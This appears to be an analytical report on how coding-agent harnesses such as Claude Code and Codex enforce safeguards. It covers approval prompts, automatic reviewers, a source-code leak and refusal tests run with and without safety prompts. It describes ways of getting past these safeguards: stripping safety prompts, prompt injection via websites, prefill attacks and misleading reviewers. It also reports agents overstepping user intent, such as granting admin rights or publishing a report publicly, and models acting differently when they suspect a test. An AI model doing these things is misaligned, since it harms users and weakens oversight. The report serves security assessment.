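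| Who or what | Do the locked settings apply? |
|---|---|
| The agent in the employer's copy of Codex | Yes, including when someone has hijacked it |
| An employee using that copy | Yes |
| An employee using a fork or another harness at work | Only if the employer blocks other harnesses |
| Anyone using their own computer and account | No |

To cover the third row, an employer has to control something other than Codex, such as which programs employees can install, which servers they can reach or which credentials they hold. These ordinary workplace controls work just as well against a 100-line harness as against a fork of Codex. They can restrain a malicious employee, but not an outside attacker, who has no employer to impose them. A vendor therefore can't count managed settings as protection against the general public.

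### How carefully people read approval prompts

An approval prompt protects a cooperative user only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It suggests that many people approve individual commands out of habit.

The 97% figure is weak evidence for this, because most of the commands were probably safe. A person who read every prompt carefully might also approve nearly all of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

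Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. While working on coding tasks in a test environment, each tester saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but didn't know what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command.

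Testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real developers might reject more than 13.6% because their own files would be at risk, whereas nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers. But this wouldn't obviously explain the decline, which is what one would expect if repeated prompts wear people out.

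Developers also admit to approving actions without much thought. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. These users may be relying on the finished code to reveal problems, but it won't show whether the agent read a private file or sent data elsewhere while working.

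Others write rules that stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". Such a rule looks like a small exception but removes most of the protection, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

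### From human approval to automatic review

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command. Users who wanted fewer interruptions could set up a sandbox, which took some maintenance, or skip the permission checks. Auto mode, which began as a research preview, gave them a third choice. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

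Auto mode handles a tool call roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own permission rules, but ignores any that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. A classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.
3. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

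Anthropic also checks material Claude reads, such as web pages and files, for planted instructions. This check runs on Anthropic's side of the connection and adds a warning to the model's input when it finds something suspicious.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers approved so many commands that adding their review would have caught only 6 of the 116 the classifier missed, or about 5%.

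Codex's equivalent is Auto-review, the second agent, which reviews actions at the edge of the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the conversation and the proposed action but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It interrupts the main agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 (nearly 93%) stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Without Auto-review, it would have interrupted users 720 times.

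In OpenAI's tests with artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as deleting data without permission. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in the three main attack categories. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's auto mode with attacks built to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve auto mode's classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show which product is safer.

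Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

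### What removable controls are good for

Most users have a reason to leave the controls on, since they don't want an agent to delete their work or send their passwords to a stranger. The controls are worthless against malicious users, who can switch them off.

The clearest evidence comes from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, with and without automatic review. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

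| Model and harness | Success rate with checks bypassed | Success rate with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The controls in Codex prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against the same model. Bypassing the checks in Codex also removes the sandbox, so the automatic reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The Claude models already resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the harness had few left to prevent.

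The test used July 2026 versions of both products, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The test's browser connection also lacked the protections in the companies' own versions. The gap between the companies may therefore be different now, but these limitations matter less for the comparison of Codex with and without its controls.

Some evidence about accidents comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the classifier might not account for the whole difference. The comparison can't show how much manual approval helps,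 because it doesn't include sessions without any approval check.

Anthropic describes three accidents that auto mode prevented among its own staff. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it was about to shut down about two thousand running jobs and delete the machines that hundreds of processors were using for training. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control. None of these users wanted the outcome, so it didn't matter that they could have turned auto mode off.

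A determined attacker can still get through. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger used a malicious website to make Claude Code run his program in auto mode. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, with success rates of 60 to 80%. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". This result is hard to reconcile with the perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test unless the 72 attacks there missed this kind of weakness. A fixed set of attacks can show that a control helps without showing how well it would stop someone who keeps looking for new ones.

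Rehberger recommends running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, since those limits don't depend on a model recognising the attack. Some users go further and put the sandbox outside the harness. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux system, where it can reach only the folders and websites the user has allowed. No vendor requires such a sandbox, and users who install one can remove it at any time.

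## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

Codex CLI and OpenHands are open source, but Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source code private. At the end of March 2026, it published that code by accident. The harness became public within hours, while the model and Anthropic's servers did not change, so the leak is a good test of whether keeping the code secret had protected anyone.

### How the code got out

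Before each release of Claude Code, a program called a bundler packs the source files into one compact file that runs normally but is hard for a person to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that connects the compact file to the original code. The security company Zscaler traces the leak to a bundler that made source maps by default and a release process that failed to leave them out. Version 2.1.88 therefore reached npm, the public registry from which users install the program, with a source map that pointed to a complete archive of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage.

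Security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X on March 31, in a post that drew more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News (2026). The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the version, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. The Hacker News soon counted 82,000 forks of a single copy on GitHub. So many copies would make the code hard to recall, but forking takes one click, so the counts don't show how many people read or ran it.

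Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic was right, the safeguards were inadequate, even though a very similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

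### The takedowns

Anthropic responded with a request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove material without first going to court. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project folders). Live in the Future explains that GitHub disabled the whole network of forks because the main leaked copy had more than 100 of them and Anthropic had stated that most infringed its copyright.

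Anthropic's first takedown request was far too broad. It hit legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which doesn't contain the program's source code. A developer known as Theo lost access to a fork that contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed (PiunikaWeb, 2026). *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the others. Takedown notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, according to GitHub figures cited by Jenkins, and Anthropic's first request briefly disabled about a sixth of that number.

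Even the broad version didn't stop the code from spreading. On the night of the leak, a developer in Korea used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in a different programming language, Python. The rewrite was still online when Jenkins wrote a month later.

She doubts that copyright law suits the problem. Claude itself reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and the US Copyright Office refuses protection where an AI system rather than a person determines the traditional elements of authorship. Courts have also not tested whether an AI-assisted rewrite of leaked code counts as an independent work.

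Even a clear legal victory would have done little for safety. Takedowns can remove public copies, which matters to a company worried about competitors, but an attacker can keep a private copy without GitHub or Anthropic knowing.

### Modified copies and malware

Modified copies of Claude Code without the telemetry and safety prompts were public within days. Jitterbit's *Why the Claude Leak is a Cautionary Tale* reports that the publisher of one of them, a rewritten version, boasted of removing every guardrail.

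That boast can only have been true of guardrails in the harness, because anyone who used such a copy with Claude still faced Anthropic's other safeguards. Without telemetry, the usage data a program reports to its maker, Anthropic knows less about how people use the program, but it still receives the prompts and tool results.

Some supposed copies of the leaked code contained malware. Zscaler found a GitHub repository that advertised a working version of the leaked program with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The download installed Vidar, which steals information from the victim's computer, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through that computer. The repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code", and its publisher kept updating the download.

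Trend Micro, another security company, dates the first of these traps to within 24 hours of the leak, and Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reported on them by April 3. According to Trend Micro, the people responsible had been running the same operation since February, using the names of more than 25 software brands as bait. They used the leak as a new lure and didn't need anything in the code itself.

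Early reports also included a researcher's warning that someone had registered five package names from the leaked code, apparently to target people who tried to build it. The Hacker News later added that Anthropic seemed to have reserved the names itself.

The malware was most dangerous to novices, who are more likely to want a ready-made copy and less able to check what is in it.

### What had been secret

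Much of Claude Code was readable before the leak. The minified program had been on npm since launch, where anyone could download it. Savchenko analysed this file in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years* and found that the bundler had shortened names and removed spaces but hadn't encrypted or obfuscated anything. About 148,000 strings were readable, including system prompts and tool descriptions. When he gave the file to Claude, it explained the code.

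Savchenko sells a tool that disguises code, so he has a commercial reason to say that ordinary bundling offers no protection. Events a year earlier support his claim, though. Anthropic removed the source map from npm after the leak of February 2025, but one developer recovered his copy by pressing undo in a text editor, according to thehuman2ai. Another published the extracted source. In early March 2025, Geoffrey Huntley used a language model to turn the compact program back into readable TypeScript, and another developer published a breakdown that included the system prompts. That month, Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub a takedown notice about copies of files from its Claude Code repository.

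Jenkins gives the 2026 leak more weight. She agrees that others had partly reverse-engineered the program, but says the leak first made clear how Claude Code assembles the context it sends to the model. The two accounts are compatible, since code can be available for a long time before most people understand it.

The table compares what the leak revealed, according to Zscaler, *Inside Claude Code* and Savchenko, with what outsiders could already work out from the published program.

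| Part | What the leak revealed | Visible before? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Full text | Yes, in plain text |
| Tools and permission checks | More than 40 tools, each with its own permission gate | Yes, with effort |
| Memory | How the harness stores notes and shortens long conversations in three stages | Yes, with effort |
| Developers' comments and file names | The original project, as Anthropic's staff see it | No |
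| Unreleased features | 44 feature switches, more than 20 of them for features not yet released | Much less clearly |
| Model weights | Nothing | No |
| Server-side safety systems | Nothing | No |

The last two rows matter most for judging safeguards. Nolan notes that Anthropic already considered Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest public model at the time, dangerous in cybersecurity because it could find unknown software flaws by itself. That ability is in the weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers, as did the systems that inspect requests. The leak did reveal some of the design of the interfaces that Claude Code uses to reach those servers. Paz worried that sophisticated attackers could learn from such details how Anthropic deploys its models and look for ways around its safeguards. This is possible, but he didn't identify a safeguard that the leak had weakened.

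### Whether secrecy had been a barrier

The case for secrecy is strongest when the attacker's target is a Claude Code user. Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, argued that attackers no longer had to rely on trial and error. It said they could study how Claude Code shortens a long conversation and write malicious instructions designed to survive the shortening, so that a hijacked agent would stay hijacked. Zscaler also warned that the leaked source would make known flaws easier to exploit and new ones easier to find.

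Soon after the leak, Particle.news' *After Claude Code Leak, Malware Lures Surface as Researchers Flag Critical Flaw* reported that the security firm Adversa AI had found a way to make Claude Code ignore a user's own rules against certain commands. The timing fits the argument that access to the source helps people find flaws, but this flaw was in the program Anthropic had been distributing, so a patient attacker might have found it without the leak. Publication also helps defenders, and in this case a security firm disclosed the flaw.

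According to The Hacker News, Claude Code could also add fake tool definitions to its requests to spoil the data of competitors who tried to train models on its output. This control relied more directly on secrecy, because it works best against people who don't know about it. It protects Anthropic's business rather than the potential victims of a malicious user.

Secrecy would have mattered for those victims if Claude Code had given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, but by March 2026 its main functions were available in other programs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined that month's source code for five open harnesses (Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenHands CLI). It assigned every source file to a component and found that one common architecture described all five. The study leaves out Claude Code, so it can't rule out that Anthropic's program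 had something extra. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) finds the same four core elements in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands. These elements are broad categories, so two programs that share them can still differ greatly in quality.

In a closer comparison of the designs, Barbaste and colleagues describe Claude Code as more prescriptive than Codex. It takes the model through research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and limits the tools that its subagents can use. Codex originally let the model organise the work and relied on its sandbox for safety. It has since added a planning mode and defined roles for subagents, and has adopted Claude Code's plugin format. The study dates from September 2026, so Codex may have made some of these changes after the leak, and perhaps because of it.

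Differences in design would matter to an attacker only if they made the agent more capable, and the tests covered earlier found little sign of that. The most relevant test is METR's comparison using Claude Opus 4.5, from February 2026, the month before the leak. METR had also tried Claude Code with two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses. So the secret code doesn't seem to have given Claude Code a large advantage, at least when the agent works alone on the kinds of tasks METR uses.

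Claude Code's more elaborate features might still help with long jobs that need several agents, which those tests barely cover. The leak could have saved a well-organised group some of the work of building such features. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* describes the roadmap as the most important part of the leak for competitors, because it shows how Anthropic is building towards longer tasks, deeper memory and cooperation between agents. A criminal group could learn from it too, but would first have to understand a very large program.

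The leak wasn't needed to remove client-side safeguards either, since a home-made harness never has them. People may have been modifying Claude Code itself before the leak. An anonymous commenter on a post by treexs wrote that modified builds with hidden features turned on had existed for a long time, though this is weak evidence.

The evidence suggests that the leak helped malicious users little. Open harnesses offered the same basic functions, much of Claude Code was already readable, and the parts that would have helped most didn't leak. Paul Price, founder of the security company Code Wall, called the leak "more embarrassing than detrimental" at the time. The known harm fell mainly on people who downloaded fake copies. This is weaker evidence than the other points, because someone who used the code in an attack would have no reason to announce it.

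Secrecy may have given Claude Code's users some protection by making flaws slower to find. But Anthropic has to send the program to every customer's computer, and language models are now good at explaining compact code, so that protection was already weakening before March 2026. An assessor should therefore give a vendor little or no credit for keeping its harness closed, and judge a safety prompt on the assumption that an attacker can read it and leave it out.

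## Refusal tests with and without the harness's safety prompts

Leaving out the vendor's safety prompt also affects one of the remaining safeguards, the model's own tendency to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test in which four Claude models received the same malicious requests with and without the safety text that Anthropic adds in Claude Code.

### How the test worked

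Anthropic wrote 49 malicious prompts on subjects such as malware, attacks that knock websites offline, and software for monitoring people without their consent. Another 61 prompts asked for work that Anthropic permits, some of it sensitive, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and some completely harmless. Each prompt ran ten times per condition, for a total of 490 malicious runs and 610 permitted ones per model. The models had Claude Code's standard tools throughout.

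The safety text consisted of a system prompt with additional instructions and a reminder to examine whether a file was malicious. The reminder was attached to the result each time the model read a file.

The reminder deals with requests that look innocent until the model opens the file. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a crash in a program without explaining what the program does, and the code turns out to record another person's keystrokes. Claude Code would show the model the code along with an instruction to check for this kind of behavior, while a home-made harness would show it only the code, so the model would have to notice the problem while looking for the bug.

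### What the safety text added

| Model | Malicious requests refused, without safety text | Malicious requests refused, with it | Permitted requests completed, without safety text | Permitted requests completed, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
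| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 84.29% | 94.43% | 98.52% |

Adding the safety text cut the share of malicious requests that Opus 4.5 accepted from 22.2% to 2.65%, or from about 109 of 490 runs to 13. Someone who removed the text would have got help from Opus 4.5 about eight times as often. The figure was about nine times for Haiku 4.5, between seven and eight for Sonnet 4.5, and a little over three for Opus 4.1, which still accepted 77 of the 490 malicious runs with the text in place.

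All four models completed slightly more of the permitted requests with the safety text than without it. I would have expected the text to make them more reluctant to do legitimate security work.

Anthropic gives no reason. Perhaps the extra instructions specified both allowed and prohibited security work. Either way, an honest customer gains nothing by removing the text, and Anthropic kept both parts in Claude Code for Opus 4.5.

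The percentages are not accurate to two decimal places. A model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so running one prompt ten times gives less information than running ten different prompts once each. At the extreme, if all ten runs of each prompt agreed, the 95% margin of error on Opus 4.5's 77.80% would be about 12 points either way, so some of the gaps between models could be due to chance. The effect of the safety text is much more certain, because both conditions used the same prompts and every model's refusal rate rose by 20 to 36 points. But Anthropic added both parts of the safety text at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

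The condition without safety text resembles a home-made harness, but a model might refuse less or more often in an attacker's harness, which would probably offer different tools and would contain the attacker's own instructions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 strongly resisted harmful system prompts, and no longer considered them a significant route to misuse. The model remained somewhat vulnerable to prefill attacks, in which the client supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to both than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The 77.80% refusal rate is therefore an estimate for a harness that only omits the safety text, and a determined programmer might lower it.

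Neither condition included safety classifiers, so the test can't show how often an attacker with a paid account would succeed. Anthropic also monitors Claude Code for malicious activity and acts against accounts.

### More than one attempt

A refusal rate is an average over single attempts, but an attacker may need only one success. The published averages put limits on the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

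With the safety text, Opus 4.5 accepted malicious requests in 13 of 490 runs, which consisted of 49 prompts run ten times each. Those 13 acceptances could have come from as few as two prompts or as many as 13, so a person who tried every prompt ten times would have got help with between 4% and 27% of them. Without the safety text, the 109 acceptances must have involved at least 11 of the prompts and could have involved all 49.

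These ranges are wide because Anthropic reported only averages. An assessor would learn much more from the number of prompts that a model accepted at least once. Repeating requests is risky for the attacker, since each malicious request gives the vendor's account monitoring another chance to detect the misuse.

### The 2026 versions of the test

Anthropic later changed the test's prompts and conditions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts, again with ten runs of each. The Claude Code system prompt is now on by default, and Anthropic reports no results without it. In October, Anthropic (2026) published results for newer models on its Transparency Hub, using the same numbers of prompts and runs.

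| Model | Malicious requests refused, September 2026 | Malicious requests refused, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 85.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 81.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 66.6% |

Opus 5's 83.6% can't safely be read as a decline from the 97.35% that Opus 4.5 scored with safety text in 2025, because the test must have changed. Haiku 4.5, the same model in both tests, refused 96.73% of malicious requests with the safety text in 2025 but only 66.6% in the October 2026 test.

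The larger set of prompts can't explain the whole drop. If Anthropic had kept the original 49 prompts and added 12 that Haiku 4.5 always accepted, the model would still have refused about 78% of the new set, assuming it refused the original prompts at its old rate. Either Anthropic also replaced or rewrote some of the original prompts, or the safety text in the newer test was less effective than the 2025 text. Anthropic may have dropped the file reminder, for instance, since it mentions only the system prompt in September. It doesn't specify in the October summary whether the system prompt was on, but Mythos 5.1 scored nearly the same in both months, which suggests that little changed between them.

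Comparisons are reasonable within one column of the table and between models in the 2025 test. Anthropic warns that updates to its tests shift older models' scores, so comparisons between September and October are rougher. Figures from 2025 and 2026 are comparable only if the same model appears in both.

The newer models also completed nearly all the permitted security requests in September, from 96.9% for Sonnet 5 to 99.7% for Opus 5. Opus 5 was also the most likely of the four to accept malicious requests, while Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 tied as the least likely. With only four models, this link between helpfulness and accepting malicious requests may be a coincidence, but it fits Anthropic's report that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused too many legitimate ones.

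### Whether refusal has moved into the weights

An attacker gains less by removing the safety prompt if training now produces the refusals that used to depend on it. The 2025 results partly support this. The four models, released from August to November 2025, refused 48%, 63%, 69% and 78% of malicious requests without any safety text, in order of release. The harness and prompts were the same for all four, so the improvement must have come from the models. Over the same releases, the increase in refusals from adding the safety text fell from 36 to 20 percentage points.

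But the prompt still cut the number of malicious requests that the newest model, Opus 4.5, accepted by 88%, compared with 70% for Opus 4.1. By this measure the prompt helped the newer model more, perhaps because that model followed instructions more reliably. Training had improved refusal both with and without the prompt, but had not made the prompt redundant.

Trained refusal seems to have kept improving in Anthropic's smallest models. In the October 2026 test, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests and Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6%. The larger models show no such steady rise, since Opus 5.5 refused fewer than Haiku 5.5. The 2026 test had no condition without the system prompt, so an assessor can't use its results to predict how these models would behave in somebody else's harness, which matters most here.

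Anthropic's chat tests still compare models with and without a system prompt. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on questions about disordered eating, through the API without a system prompt and on its chat site, claude.ai, with one. The share of answers that were not harmless was 4.3% without the prompt and 0.6% with it. For Opus 5, the shares were 3.1% and 0.3%. These reductions are proportionally about as large as those in Claude Code a year earlier.

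The system prompt doesn't help in every area. In long conversations about elections, where a simulated user kept trying to get improper help, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 90% of the time without the prompt and its twin Fable 5.1 did so 88% of the time with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The benefit may come from specific directions, such as the claude.ai prompt's instruction to avoid precise diet figures when a user shows signs of disordered eating.

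Safety prompts are also useful to vendors because a prompt is much quicker to change than a model. When Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely fixed the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. Until then, programs that used the API directly did not get the fix unless their developers wrote a similar prompt. Anthropic asks developers to do this where their users may be in distress.

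### Chat, coding and computer use

Refusal rates also depend heavily on which requests a tester chooses. Anthropic ran two other tests of malicious use on the four 2025 models, both without additional safeguards. One used 150 prohibited coding requests, and the other used 112 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a computer, such as compiling a marketing list of people who had posted about gambling addiction.

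| Model | 150 coding requests | 49 requests in Claude Code, without safety text | 112 computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 77.80% | 88.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 69.39% | 72.32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 63.06% | 83.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.0% | 48.16% | 66.96% |

Opus 4.1 refused 96% of the 150 coding requests but fewer than half of the 49 requests in Claude Code. This 48-point difference is larger than the effect of the safety text on any model. Anthropic considered the 150-request test too easy to still be informative. A vendor that published only that test's result could accurately report a high refusal rate without showing that the model accepts most requests in a harder set.

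The two coding tests also used different tools, so some of the difference might come from the harness. Vendors train much of a model's refusal behaviour on conversations, and that behaviour might weaken when the model is running commands. Some of Anthropic's 2026 figures seem to support this. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave a safe response to 99.67% of harmful chat requests about elections, but it refused only 85.71% of the harmful computer tasks. However, the requests covered such different subjects that this alone could easily explain the gap. Some of the computer tasks are also fairly mild, such as refreshing a web page to inflate its visitor count, and a model may not classify them as harmful in any setting.

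To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester would have to send identical requests to one model in chat and in several harnesses, with no safety text in any of them. None of the tests described here does this. They show that the text a harness adds can greatly change how often a model refuses, but not whether the harness's tools or loop structure matter too. The earlier experiments on coding ability can't settle this, because a model that fixes bugs equally well in two harnesses might still refuse at different rates.

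### What openly malicious requests can't show

The malicious prompts in Anthropic's tests either show clear bad intent or ask for something its policy prohibits. Real attackers can lie about why they want something, and the same security work may be legal or criminal depending on who owns the target. A model can't check a user's claim to have permission.

In Claude Code, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. But in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through simulated situations, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. It also refused less often on the computer tasks, at 85.71% compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. An assessor who had only the Claude Code test would have ranked the two models the wrong way round for an attacker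 with a plausible story. The Claude Code test also doesn't cover attackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

Fixed prompts also don't adapt when a model refuses. Anthropic makes the same point about prompt injection, and has measured the difference with an automated attacker that refines its attempts, built by the AI security company Gray Swan. Against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, without extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 29.9% and 87.5%. These numbers don't apply directly to refusal tests, because hijacking an honest user's agent is a different problem from persuading a model to help a dishonest user.

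Another Gray Swan benchmark is more relevant because it includes jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get past a model's refusals. Its attacks came from a public competition in which thousands of people refined their methods against leading models, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. Opus 4.5 resisted them better than competing models, but Anthropic concluded that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks did.

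A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the model's help would be once it accepted. The 22.2% of runs that Opus 4.5 accepted without safety text didn't necessarily produce working malware. Anthropic tests ability separately, on versions of its models with reduced safety training. In one such test, a version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting and scored 29.5 out of 32, compared with 24 for Mythos 5. The targets were simulated, so the score may be weak evidence of the effect on real voters. But it suggests that an accepted request can be more useful to an attacker with each new model, even if the refusal rate stays the same.

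Finally, models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, discussed in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, tools that read the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

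That audit is separate from the Claude Code test, but a blunt request for malware may well look like a test to a model, which might then refuse more readily. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5's awareness of testing was not hiding bad behaviour to a significant degree. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and the later models in cheema's comparison seem to act more and more often on the suspicion that they are being tested.

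## Anthropic's attempt to admit only its own client

A vendor could make its safety prompts and approval checks harder to avoid by having its servers accept requests only from its own harness. In 2026 Anthropic tried something like this for customers on Claude subscriptions. It said its reasons were support and cost, and the rule never applied to customers who paid by the token. But the dispute over the rule shows how hard it is for a vendor to know which program is sending it requests.

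### From the January block to the October credits

A program can reach Claude through a subscriber's Claude account or a developer's API key. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, up to $200 for an individual, for use within limits, while developers pay for every token. Heavy users save a lot with a subscription. A Hacker News commenter quoted by VentureBeat said a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. OpenCode and several other outside harnesses gave their users the subscription price by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

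On January 9, 2026, the servers began refusing subscription logins from these harnesses. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a developer who uses both Claude Code and OpenCode, complains that Anthropic gave no notice and didn't update its consumer terms until about six weeks later. In January, Anthropic maintained that its terms already prohibited the impersonation. When it spelled out the rule in its documentation in February, users protested, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. In March, OpenCode removed support for Claude logins after legal demands from Anthropic.

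Anthropic widened the restrictions in early April, when Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run around the clock. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that the change would apply to OpenClaw first and to other harnesses within weeks. Subscribers could still use these tools with Claude if they bought "extra usage" or supplied an API key.

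In May, Anthropic announced that it would allow outside tools on subscriptions again from June 15, but their use would be charged at API prices against a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. The credit would also have covered Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and the mode that runs Claude Code from a script. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that even Claude Code would draw on the credit when run inside the editor. Many subscribers saw the offer as a price rise. Anthropic paused the plan before it took effect, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that the SDK, the script mode and third-party apps would still draw on ordinary subscription limits.

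This apparently didn't cover every outside harness. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described signing in to Pi with a Claude subscription and still having to pay by the token. Anthropic may have meant apps built on its own SDK, not a separate harness like Pi.

Since October 7, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have included monthly API credits. Subscribers spend them through an API key, so the credits should work in any harness. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still limits the subscription login to Claude Code and the company's other apps, and tells developers of other products to use API keys. A business that offers Claude Code inside its own product must leave the program unmodified.

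The paid API accepted any harness throughout, so the block couldn't stop an adversary willing to pay for each use. Small jobs cost little. In Liu and Han's tests, each attempt at a hard programming task cost about 40 cents, and a thief with a stolen API key wouldn't have to pay it.

### Support, cost and competition

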